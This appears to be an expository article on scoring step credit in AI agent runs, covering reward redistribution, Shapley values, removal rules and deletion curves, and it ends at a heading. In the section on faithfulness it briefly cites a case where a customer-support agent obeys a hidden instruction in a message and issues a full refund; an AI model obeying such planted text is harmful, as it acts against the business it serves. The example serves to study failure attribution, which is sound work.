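# Scoring step credit in agent trajectories against interventions: deletion, insertion, sufficiency and rank correlation

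## Step credit, interventions and the value of a subset of steps

Step credit is the share of an outcome that a credit method assigns to one step in an AI agent's run. The agent is usually a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as calling a tool or opening a page, and reading the result. An action and the resulting observation make up one step. A trajectory is the record of all the steps in a run and its final outcome. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding good runs. The reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks whether the task succeeded, so the learning algorithm has to decide which earlier steps deserve credit for it.

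Long runs make that decision hard. Chenchen Zhang (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and gives the length of agent runs as 10 to more than 100 turns. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, compares a run's reward with the average over a group of runs on the same task and applies the difference equally to every token in the run. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

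Credit methods replace this flat number with a separate one for each step. One way to evaluate these numbers is to compare them with the results of interventions, in which an evaluator deliberately changes a step and measures the outcome again.

### RUDDER and reward redistribution

Reward redistribution means spreading one final reward over the earlier steps that led to it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, built the version that many later methods start from. They train a recurrent neural network (an LSTM, which carries a memory from one time step to the next) on finished runs. The network learns to predict the return, which is the total reward of the run, from whatever part of the run it has read so far. Write $\hat g_t$ for the prediction after step $t$. The credit of step $t$ is the change in the prediction:

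$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

If the predicted return goes from 0.3 to 0.8 when a game character picks up a key, that step receives a credit of 0.5. Steps that don't change the prediction receive no credit. Over a whole run the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credits add up to the last prediction (taking the prediction before the first step as zero). If the true return differs from the last prediction, RUDDER adds the difference as one extra reward after the end of the run.

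Keeping the total reward of every run unchanged guarantees that redistribution doesn't change the expected return of any policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The best policies therefore remain the best, however badly the method spreads the reward, but a good spread makes learning faster. Learning is easiest when each step receives the difference between consecutive Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected return after a given action in a given state. The expected reward from later steps is then always zero, so the learner can estimate an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards it receives.

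Adding RUDDER to a standard training algorithm raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari games. It did well in games where rewards come late, such as Bowling, where the final score rose from about 56 to 192. Chenchen Zhang traces several methods for language models back to the same idea, including RED, which spreads a reward over tokens, and SPA-RL, in which a small network estimates progress. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes a variant that doesn't use prediction differences and instead passes reward backwards along a graph of explanations, from an outcome to the events that explain it and then to the events that explain those. The procedure is "conservative", meaning that it moves reward to different points in time but keeps the total the same.

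### Why a correct sum proves little

The credits for a run of $n$ steps must sum to the return, which gives only one equation for $n$ values. Uniform redistribution satisfies it by giving every step the same credit. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes this as the assumption that all state-action pairs contribute equally to the return. Putting the entire reward on one useless step would also satisfy the equation. The theorem about optimal policies covers all of these cases, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that RUDDER's proofs protect learning even before the redistribution is optimal. This is useful in training, but because the protection doesn't depend on an optimal redistribution, it is not evidence that the credit is right.

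RUDDER's credits are constrained by more than their sum, since a trained predictor determines how the reward is distributed. But the credits are changes in a prediction, and a prediction can change or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with what a step caused. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one such failure "explaining away". Suppose an agent must take a key to open a door. Once it has the key, every later state shows this, so the network can predict the reward from the last state alone, and the step that picked up the key gets no credit. To avoid this, they feed the network the changes between consecutive states, in which the key appears only when the agent takes it.

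The remedy helps but does not always work. The paper reports explaining away in the game Double Dunk and spurious redistributed rewards in Hero, where the final score fell from about 32,400 to 15,100. The check that reward had landed on relevant events was "visual confirmation", which relies on a person watching the game to judge whether the placement is sensible. The placements were sensible in Bowling, where the reward appeared at the actions that steer the ball, and in Venture, where it appeared when the player entered a room with treasure.

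Differences between predictions measure the new information each step provides, so a necessary step can get no credit even when the predictor is perfect. Suppose a policy logs in at the second step of every run. The prediction before the login already accounts for it, so the login doesn't change the prediction and gets no credit, although a run without it would fail.

Luck also makes credit hard to assign. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small decision problem where the first action selects a "Skill" or "Luck" branch. On the Skill branch, one choice of last action always yields a reward of 1 and the other yields 0. On the Luck branch, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the last action is, so that action should receive no credit in a lucky run. Among the methods they tested, only their own and the advantage (a Q-value minus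 the average value of the state) gave it zero, and only their own also gave the first action more credit in the skilful run than in the lucky one. They designed both the test and the winning method, so the experiment alone is weak evidence. Their criticism of RUDDER and its relatives is harder to dismiss. These methods are not grounded in counterfactuals, because they do not compare the outcome with what a different action would have produced.

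More logged runs do not necessarily make up for this, as Chenchen Zhang shows with a short proof. A hidden coin comes up 0 or 1, the agent always happens to choose the action with the same number, and every logged run succeeds. In one world, action 1 always works and action 0 works only when the coin shows 0. In another, action 0 always works and action 1 works only when the coin shows 1. Both worlds produce the same log, but choosing action 1 over action 0 raises the average success rate by one half in the first world and lowers it by one half in the second. No method that uses only the text history, the actions and the rewards can therefore recover even the sign of the credit. For a real agent, the coin could be a database entry that never appears in the transcript. Restoring the run to the point before the action and executing both actions from there does distinguish the two worlds.

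### Subset values, step effects and Shapley values

In this example, an agent must buy an item. Step A logs in. Step B finds the product code by search, step C finds the same code in an e-mail, and step D reads a help page. The agent then places the order. The run succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps A and at least one of B and C, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

The value $v(S)$ of a set $S$ of steps is the probability of success when the run keeps only those steps. A stated removal rule fixes how a step is removed and what happens afterwards. In this example, $v(\varnothing)=v(\{A\})=v(\{B,C,D\})=0.1$ and $v(\{A,B\})=v(\{A,B,C,D\})=0.9$. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the same kind of function for failures of language-model agents. It holds the steps in $S$ at their original actions, lets the agent decide the others afresh, and counts how often the bad outcome occurs.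 The value has to be a probability because the same agent, restarted from the same point, can act differently.

A step effect is the measured change in success probability when an evaluator removes or replaces one step. For removal, with $N$ as the set of all steps, it is

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same subtraction to events in agent runs. It starts with the utility of the full run and subtracts the utility obtained by deleting, replacing or neutralizing the event and rerunning from that point. Some credit methods use such a difference as the credit. Chenchen Zhang describes one, SPRO, that masks a step in a written solution and records how far the probability of a correct answer falls.

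In the purchase run, removing A lowers success by 0.8, while removing B, C or D alone has no effect. If either B or C is removed, the other still supplies the product code, and the help page in D never mattered. The removal effects therefore give the two steps that found the code the same score as a step that contributed nothing. Removing B and C together lowers success by 0.8.

Single removals can also overcount. Suppose the e-mail did not exist and the run consisted of A, B and D. Removing either A or B alone would lower success by 0.8, so the two effects sum to 1.6, although the steps together raise success by only 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. Shah describes an equivalent case in which a failure needs two mistakes. If the other mistake is held in place, each one looks fully responsible and the effects sum to about 2. If the agent instead decides the other step afresh, each effect is near zero.

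The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by asking what a step adds in every possible company. Start from an empty run, add the steps one at a time in some order, and note how much success rises when step $i$ enters. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all orders. Li and colleagues write it as a sum over subsets, with $n$ steps in the run:

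$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come before $i$.

In the purchase run, adding D never changes success, so $\phi_D=0$ and only the order of A, B and C matters. In each of the six possible orders, success jumps by 0.8 when the run first contains both A and a code from B or C. The jump happens at B in the order A, B, C, at C in the order A, C, B, and at A in the other four. The Shapley value of A is therefore $\tfrac46\times0.8=0.533$, and B and C get $\tfrac16\times0.8=0.133$ each.

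Three properties make these values attractive as credit. They sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which is 0.8 here. Steps that play the same part, like B and C, receive the same amount, and a step that never changes the outcome receives zero. Shah tested a sampling estimator on an artificial run with a known answer, in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed. The estimator gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step approximately zero. The estimates summed to 0.909, against a true value of 0.91.

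Computing exact Shapley values requires $v(S)$ for every subset of steps, and each $v(S)$ requires repeated executions of the agent. Four steps have 16 subsets, but 20 steps have more than a million. Exact values are therefore impractical for most real runs, and evaluators either sample orders of the steps or use single removals instead. The Shapley value also depends on the removal rule. Li and colleagues, for instance, replace actions with ones from a baseline policy rather than deleting them, and a different baseline can change the credit.

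### What "faithful" means

The vocabulary comes from research on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Step credit instead describes how a run's outcome depends on its steps, so it is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the effects of interventions on the outcome.

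The shift matters for RUDDER, whose credits are the exact changes in its predictor's output. The credits therefore describe the predictor accurately, but they may not describe the run.

Plausible credit can easily be unfaithful. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A reader of the transcript will want to blame the call that issued the refund, but the agent had already decided by then. Asking another language model to read the transcript does not solve this. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the responsible step. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using any human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model works would not need the explanation.

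An explanation can also be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and would perform better. Similarly, if developers judge step credit by whether training on it improves the agent, credit that doesn't reflect the steps' actual effects can still pass the test.

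Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, collected one batch of runs on simulated retail customer-service tasks and trained the same model on it in several ways, changing only how the final reward signal was distributed across the turns. Uniform credit gave a held-out task score of 0.563, compared with 0.522 for the untrained model. Credit concentrated on the turns where the database showed progress gave 0.510, and equally concentrated credit on randomly chosen turns gave 0.513. On the four random seeds that allow a direct comparison, crediting random turns scored 0.014 higher than crediting progress turns, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

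Their explanation is that success took a chain of five to eight tool calls, while in 98% of runs all the visible progress came in a single turn, the final write to the database. Concentrating credit on any one turn left most of the chain without credit. The comparison covers one training update and too few seeds to show that the two versions are equal. Still, a developer who looked only at the training scores would have preferred to give every turn the same credit, and would have had no reason to prefer progress turns to random ones.

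There is also a theoretical reason to judge the ranking of steps separately from the success of training. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) points to an old result about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. Adding to a step's credit any number that depends on the history before the action, but not on the action itself, leaves the expected policy update unchanged. This can completely reorder the steps by credit, and even move a useless step to the top, without harming what the agent learns on average, so successful training does not require a correct ranking.

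Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so every method fails on some input, and they ask for a graded measure. Step credit simplifies too. In the purchase run, $v$ has 16 values, and any credit method reduces them to four numbers. Those four numbers can't show that B matters only if C is missing. Removal effects and Shapley values summarize the same $v$ differently, and they disagree about whether B deserves more credit than D. Credit can therefore agree with one set of interventions and disagree with another, so anyone who claims that it is faithful has to name the interventions that support the claim.

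### Two credits for the same run

Suppose the purchase succeeded and earned a reward of 1, and two credit methods, P and Q, divide it as follows.

| Step | Removal effect | Shapley value | Credit from P | Credit from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logs in | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B: finds the code by search | 0 | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C: finds the code in an e-mail | 0 | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
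| D: reads a help page | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both columns of credit sum to 1, while the Shapley values sum to 0.8. No step accounts for the missing 0.2. Of this, 0.1 is the chance of success with no steps kept, and the other 0.1 is luck, because the run had a 0.9 chance of success and succeeded.

Either credit could come from a RUDDER-style predictor. If the prediction starts at zero and the steps happen in alphabetical order, predictions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00 after the four steps produce P, and predictions of 0.35, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00 produce Q. Both predictors give 1.00 for the finished run, so neither the sum of the credits nor the accuracy of the final prediction is a reason to prefer one credit over the other.

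P correctly ranks the login first but places the help page above both steps that found the product code. Q ranks the help page last but places the search above the login, the one step the run cannot do without. How serious each fault is depends on which steps an evaluator removes or keeps, and the standard scores will differ on which method is better.

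## What it means to remove a step from an agent run

A step in an agent run is harder to remove than a pixel in a picture. An evaluator can paint a pixel grey without changing the others, but removing a step changes the state in which later steps run. If an agent shopping online never logs in, the site shows it different pages, and some of its later actions may no longer be possible. The evaluator therefore has to decide what happens to the rest of the run. That decision determines which causal question the experiment answers and can change the measured effect of a step from large to zero.

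### Four removal rules

| Removal rule | What the evaluator does | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Text deletion | Deletes the step's text from the finished transcript and measures the probability that the model now gives to the recorded answer | Does the answer depend on this text when the other text stays in place? |
| Skipping | Restarts the environment and executes the recorded actions without this one | Could the other recorded actions have succeeded without it? |
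| Fresh continuation | Deletes or replaces the step and lets the agent choose all later actions afresh | How much worse does the agent do without the step when it can adapt? |
| Redrawing | Returns to the moment before the step and lets the same agent choose this action and all later ones again | How much does the outcome change if the agent decides again from here? |

Step B of the purchase run is the search that finds the product code. Under text deletion, the evaluator removes the search and its result from the transcript and measures the probability of the recorded order. The e-mail from step C still contains the code, so the probability should hardly change.

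Skipping B can produce an effect of 1 or 0, depending on how the log records the purchase. Suppose the shop always responds the same way and the recorded action was "buy the first search result". Without the search there is no result to buy, so the purchase fails. The code is still in the e-mail, but the evaluator can't use it when replaying a fixed list of actions. If the recorded action was typing the code into an order form, the action already contains the code, and the purchase succeeds even if the evaluator skips both B and C.

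In a fresh continuation, the agent notices that it has no code. It can open the e-mail or search again, so success stays near 0.9 and B has almost no effect. The login in step A can lose its effect too, because a logged-out agent can log in. The earlier values for this run, in which removing A lowers success by 0.8, are therefore for an agent that cannot repeat a missing step and places the order using only what the kept steps provide. If it could repeat any step freely, $v(S)$ would be about 0.9 for every set of steps, and every Shapley value would be about zero.

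Redrawing B also has little effect if the agent usually searches at that point, because the second choice usually repeats the first. If the agent always logs in at step A, redrawing that step produces another login, so the evaluator measures no effect even though no run can succeed without the login. Credits based on changes in a prediction also miss such steps.

### Deleting text from a transcript

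Text deletion is the cheapest rule because it needs no environment. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, applied it and two related rules to written reasoning, where a step is a sentence or calculation rather than an action. They replaced one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject area and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell:

$$s_i=\log\frac{p_0}{p_i}$$

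Here $p_0$ is the probability of the original answer after the original reasoning, and $p_i$ is the probability of the same answer after the change to step $i$. A score of $s_i$ means the change made the answer $e^{s_i}$ times less likely.

In the static version, the later steps stay as they were. In the regenerated version, the model writes new later steps after reading the false one. The third version, truncation, deletes the step and everything after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model (Qwen3-4B) trained only on final answers scored 0.30 on the static version, 0.59 on the regenerated one and 2.54 on truncation. A score of 2.54 means that the answer became about 13 times less likely, and a score of 0.30 means about 1.3 times less likely.

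Static scores can be low because later steps already contain the result of the step that changed. If the model works out its answer in the last line, altering an earlier line has little effect. Swaroop and colleagues say that regeneration typically gives higher scores because the reasoning can then change direction. However, for Mistral-7B on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, they found a higher score without regeneration (2.05) than with it (1.04). This may be because the model can correct the false statement when it regenerates the later steps.

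Truncating the purchase run at B removes B, C and D together, so the score measures what all three steps add and can't be the credit of B alone. Truncation is better suited to finding the point at which the model has settled on its answer. It also avoids a problem with replacement, where an odd sentence can disturb the model whatever step it replaces. Swaroop and colleagues excluded texts with scores above 8 from their training data because these texts were typically incoherent. A very large drop after replacement may therefore reflect the replacement more than the step.

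The main weakness of text deletion for agents is that it doesn't change the environment, so deleting the login from a transcript does not log the agent out. Deletion can show that the model relied on some text when it chose its answer, but not that the shop would have refused the order without a login.

### Skipping a step and replaying the rest

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, carried out the removal in the environment itself. They worked with ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "open drawer 1". Starting from a successful run, they skip one step and execute the recorded later actions. Some of these may have become impossible, which ALFWorld signals with the message "Nothing happens". The steps that fail in this way are the dependent steps of step $t$:

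$$\mathcal D(t)=\{\,j>t:\ a_j\notin\mathcal A(s_j^{-t})\,\}$$

In this definition, $a_j$ is the recorded action at step $j$, $s_j^{-t}$ is the state at step $j$ when the run has skipped step $t$, and $\mathcal A$ gives the actions possible in a state. If the task still succeeds without step $t$ and its dependent steps, all of them are labelled "redundant". If it fails, step $t$ is labelled "necessary". The test moves from the first step to the last, and steps already labelled redundant stay out of every later replay.

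In one example the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It walks to two drawers and opens each one, but finds no knife. It then walks to a countertop, takes a knife, walks to the sink, cleans the knife, walks to the side table and puts it there. Skipping the walk to a drawer makes it impossible to open that drawer, but the task still succeeds, so all four drawer steps are redundant. Skipping the walk to the countertop makes it impossible to take, clean or place the knife. Skipping the cleaning blocks no later action, but the task fails because the knife on the table is dirty. An evaluator who checked only whether the later actions still worked would miss that the cleaning is necessary.

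Looking in the drawers was reasonable because the agent didn't know where the knife was. Those steps count as redundant only because the recorded actions after them go straight to the right countertop. If the agent hadn't looked in the drawers and had to choose its next actions afresh, it might well look in them next.

This problem is worse for steps that only gather information. Reading a thermometer doesn't change the environment, so skipping it can never make a fixed list of later actions fail, even if the agent chose those actions because of the reading. Wen and colleagues therefore label all such steps necessary without testing them. They report that these steps are a small minority in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but a substantial share in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated experiments. In the purchase run, B, C and D only find or read information, so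 this rule would label all three necessary, including the useless help page.

Even for the steps that the test covers, "necessary" can be too strong a label. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, wanders into the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The detour and the return are both pointless, but skipping only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, and the task fails. The procedure avoids this problem here because it tests steps in a fixed order and drops the bathroom visit before it tests the return.

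The order of testing creates a different problem when two steps can do the same job. The procedure tests the earlier step first and drops it, because the later one is enough. When it then removes the later step, the task fails, so it labels that step necessary. Removal effects and Shapley values would score the two steps equally, as they do B and C. The labels describe one shortened run that works, which may be enough for training an agent to avoid wasted steps.

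Skipping is attractive because replaying recorded actions needs no calls to a language model. On ALFWorld, the tests added about 61 seconds to each training iteration, compared with 117 seconds for generating new runs. Skipping requires the environment to respond identically every time, so each case needs only one execution and $v(S)$ is always 0 or 1. That requirement rules out many real settings, such as a website whose stock changes between the original run and the replay.

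### Removing a document and letting the agent continue

A rule for removing a passage from a search agent's run needs to let the agent choose its later steps without having read that passage. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention her party. The agent put her name into its next search, which found the answer. If an evaluator removed the first passage and replayed the recorded searches, the second query would still contain her name, so the passage would seem useless.

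They therefore used fresh continuation. Their agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search Wikipedia up to four times and read up to ten passages per search. They ran it on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from more than one article. For each document the agent had read, they deleted that document from the search results, kept everything before that point, and let the agent continue with the remaining documents. They set the model's temperature to 0 to limit random variation, so that it always picked its most probable next word.

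Their measure of causal utility adds up three differences between the original run and the rerun: how much worse the final answer became, how much worse the next search was at finding the relevant articles, and how many extra turns the agent needed. They rescale each difference to between 0 and 1 using the range they observed. A document that changes nothing scores $0.5+0.5+0.4=1.4$, so a score above 1.4 means the document helped on balance. Static utility is how much a separate reader's answer improves when it receives the document along with the question, with no search history.

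Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between static and causal utility was −0.026, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated. The study found that 35.72% of the documents helped the agent but not the reader, as the passage on Lingle did. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against counting this share as a second finding. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader and 36.85% helped the agent, so even if the two measures were unrelated, 35.63% of documents would help the agent but not the reader.

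The reader was also very weak, so the static measure had little variation that could correlate with anything. To address this, the study replaced the reader with two standard scores for how well a document matches a query. The correlation was then −0.016, but this check used only the 9,600 observations on which the two scores agreed, dropping almost 59% of the data.

The proposed mechanism also has some direct support. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. A further prediction was that the names carried forward would come mainly from the documents that helped only the agent, but this did not hold in the full sample.

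The result is good evidence that a document's usefulness on its own is a poor guide to what this agent loses without it. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because the agent was rerun only once per document and random differences between runs pull a correlation towards zero. Deleting a document also improved the answer by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the measured effects may therefore come from the agent taking a different path after any change to what it reads, whether or not the document mattered.

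### Redrawing a step also redraws what follows

Redrawing a step avoids having to invent a replacement, because the agent chooses one as it normally would. Shah uses redrawing as the basic operation of *Causal Agent Replay*. The tool keeps the actions before step $k$, lets the same agent choose again at step $k$ and every later step, and repeats this several times to estimate how often the bad outcome occurs.

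Redrawing an early step also redraws the later step that decided the run. Suppose a run has three steps, its outcome is bad exactly when the second decision is wrong, and the agent gets that decision wrong 30% of the time, as it did in the recorded run. Redrawing the second step lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing the irrelevant first step does the same, because the agent then makes the second decision again. Redrawing the third step changes nothing. An evaluator who ranked steps by the size of these effects would wrongly rank the first and second steps equally.

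Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could have saved the run. In the example it is the second step. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run of this kind, whose middle step was known to be decisive. The rule picked that step, and redrawing anything after it had no significant effect.

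This check is useful but easy, because a single step determined the outcome. When a failure requires two wrong decisions, redrawing either can prevent it, but the rule names only the later one. The tool also estimates Shapley values, which split the blame between the two. The rule also depends on statistical power. With too few continuations, it misses a real but modest effect late in the run and assigns the blame to an earlier step.

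Another way to deal with the problem is to subtract. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define $v_t$ as the expected outcome given the first $t$ steps of the run, and the contribution of step $t$ as

$$\Delta_t=v_t-v_{t-1}$$

In the three-step example, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.3 before and after the first step, then 1 after both the second and the third. The contributions are 0, 0.7 and 0, so the irrelevant first step gets no credit. This is RUDDER's subtraction with measured values instead of a network's predictions. It still gives no credit to a login that the agent always performs.

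### Comparing actions from the same history

To give such a step an effect, the evaluator has to make the agent do something else. He and colleagues define the effect of putting action $a'$ in place of action $a$ at step $t$ as

$$\theta_t(a,a')=\mathbb E\left[\,Y_{A_t=a'}-Y_{A_t=a}\mid\tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the final outcome, $A_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ is the prefix, meaning everything before that step. Both branches share this prefix, take different actions at step $t$, and then run to their own outcomes. The sign depends on the order in which the two actions are compared, and a harmful substitution gives a negative number.

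The study applied this to agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a reported problem, using 499 such tasks from 12 repositories. When the agent kept choosing the same action on repeated tries, the researchers substituted another action and actually ran it. They never made up tool output, because changing what the agent observes is a different intervention from changing what it does. *Bridge Evidence* changes the observation by keeping the search the same and removing one of its results. A step consists of an action and an observation, so "removing the search" could mean removing either one.

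A common alternative is to give a language model the complete transcript and ask which step was to blame. The model is given the later steps and the final outcome, while $\theta_t$ depends only on the history before the step and averages over everything that could follow. The later steps result partly from the step being judged and partly from other things, such as how hard the task was. If an agent opens the wrong file early and gives a wrong answer at the end, the transcript shows one path between the two events, but not how often the agent would have recovered, or how often it would have failed after opening the right file.

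He and colleagues tested whether seeing later steps changes which step a judge blames, keeping the judge and its instructions the same. With the later steps visible, the blamed step moved later in 59 of 70 runs and did not move in 10. The average shift was 0.54 of the run's length. On a shared set of 23 runs, three judge models all showed a shift toward later steps. Nine in ten of the original judge's choices fell on steps that used or revealed one of the correct files, although such steps made up only 41% of the total.

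This shows that the judge's answer depends heavily on information that a prefix-conditioned effect leaves out. It doesn't prove that the judge was right when it saw less, because replay in this study was too noisy to establish which step mattered in any single run. He and colleagues conclude that such judges measure relevance to the task, and a relevant step need not have changed the outcome. Restarting the task without some tool or type of step also fails to measure $\theta_t$, because it discards the history in which the agent made the decision.

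### What a reported effect has to include

A measured effect is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the removal rule, what replaced the step, what chose the later actions, and how many continuations the estimate uses. The studies above differ on nearly all of these.

| Study | Removal | Replacement | Who continues | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, static version | One reasoning step | An irrelevant fact | Nobody: the later text stays | None |
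| Wen and colleagues | One action and those that depend on it | Nothing | The recorded actions | One, in a deterministic environment |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | One document from a search result | Nothing: the other documents remain | The same agent at temperature 0 | One per document |
| He and colleagues | The agent's choice at a step | Another draw, or a substituted action | The same agent | Eight per starting point |

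The choice of what replaces a removed step matters because a blank, an error message and a false search result give the agent different reasons to change course. If the agent continues, the evaluator must also specify whether the agent may repeat the missing step. With eight continuations, each scored as success or failure, the measured success rate can change only in increments of 0.125, so a single comparison can't resolve smaller effects. Fresh continuations also require restoring the environment, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* points out that the text of a run is not enough for this when there is hidden state or an outside service has changed.

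For step B, a usable report might say that the evaluator replaced the search result with "no results found", let the same agent continue with the search tool switched off, and counted successes in 100 continuations with the original result and 100 without it. If the search tool were left on, the counts would mostly measure whether the agent searches again.

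## Deletion curves and comprehensiveness

Once an evaluator has fixed a removal rule, they can test step credit with a deletion curve, which plots the probability of success after removing the step with the most credit, then the top two, and so on until no steps remain. Good credit ranks the steps that mattered at the top, so the curve falls early and the area under it is small. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of success after removing the top k steps, for one chosen k.

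### From heat maps to agent runs

Both scores come from research on explaining classifiers. A heat map rates each pixel's importance to a classifier's decision about an image. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) perturbed image regions in the order given by the heat map and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The best of the three methods they compared was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's output among the pixels, much as reward redistribution divides a return among steps. Samek and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the pixels' shares add up to the output, but they still tested the heat maps by perturbation. Their work led to the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop below the curve's starting value, with larger values being better.

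*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion metric in the form most later work uses, with the area under the curve as the score. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to grading heat maps against human-drawn boxes around objects. A classifier may recognize a car partly by the road, and grading against a box around the car would penalize a heat map that correctly showed this. Grading step credit against a person's opinion of which step mattered has the same problem.

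For deletion, RISE replaces pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Similarly, an agent that is free to log in again after its login step is deleted can restore what was removed, so its deletion curve stays flat however credit was assigned.

In their supplementary material, Petsiuk and colleagues write the procedure as a short loop that removes the next batch of pixels and records the output until nothing is left. For a run of $n$ steps, the loop becomes:

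1. Execute the complete run several times under the stated removal rule to estimate $v(N)$.
2. Sort the steps by credit, highest first, and call the first $k$ of them $T_k$.
3. For each $k$ from 1 to $n$, go back to the original run, remove all of $T_k$ together, execute the result several times and record the share of successes, $d_k=v(N\setminus T_k)$.
4. Plot $d_k$ against $k/n$, starting from $d_0=v(N)$, and compute the area with trapezoids:

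$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2}$$

With 100 executions per point, a run of 20 steps needs 2,100 executions.

### Comprehensiveness at one point and at every point

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness for text classifiers. They deleted the words that an explanation had selected and measured how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell. For step credit, the same subtraction is

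$$\mathrm{COMP}_k=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k)$$

A high value means that the top $k$ steps mattered as a group. A negative value means that the run did better without them.

If the deletion curve and comprehensiveness use the same removal rule, the curve's height at $k$ is $v(N)-\mathrm{COMP}_k$, so the curve also gives comprehensiveness at every $k$. This no longer holds if the evaluator draws the curve by skipping steps but computes comprehensiveness by deleting text, because each rule defines a different $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in attribution based on Shapley values, and it matters just as much here.

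DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average number of words that people had marked as evidence in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this is hard to do without marked evidence, which agent runs usually lack. The alternative is to average over several values of $k$. DeYoung and colleagues did this for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and called the result AOPC, after the image score. In a run of four steps, only the 50% level covers a whole step, so an evaluator should use every $k$ for short runs instead.

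The purchase run shows how the two scores behave. The steps are removed in the order A, D, B, C when using credit from P, and in the order B, A, C, D when using credit from Q.

| Steps removed | Success, P's order | $\mathrm{COMP}_k$ for P | Success, Q's order | $\mathrm{COMP}_k$ for Q | Mean success, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
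| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The trapezoids add up to $(0.5+0.1+0.1+0.1)/4=0.20$ for P and $(0.9+0.5+0.1+0.1)/4=0.40$ for Q. P is better by area, and also by comprehensiveness at $k=1$, where it scores 0.8 and Q scores 0. At $k=2$ both score 0.8, so an evaluator who chose $k=2$ would see no difference.

Averaging $\mathrm{COMP}_k$ over all five rows gives an AOPC of 0.64 for P and 0.48 for Q. The area and this average always rank the credits for one run in the same order. This is because every deletion curve for the run starts at $v(N)$ and ends at $v(\varnothing)$, and the two scores differ only in how much weight they give those endpoints.

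### The random-order baseline

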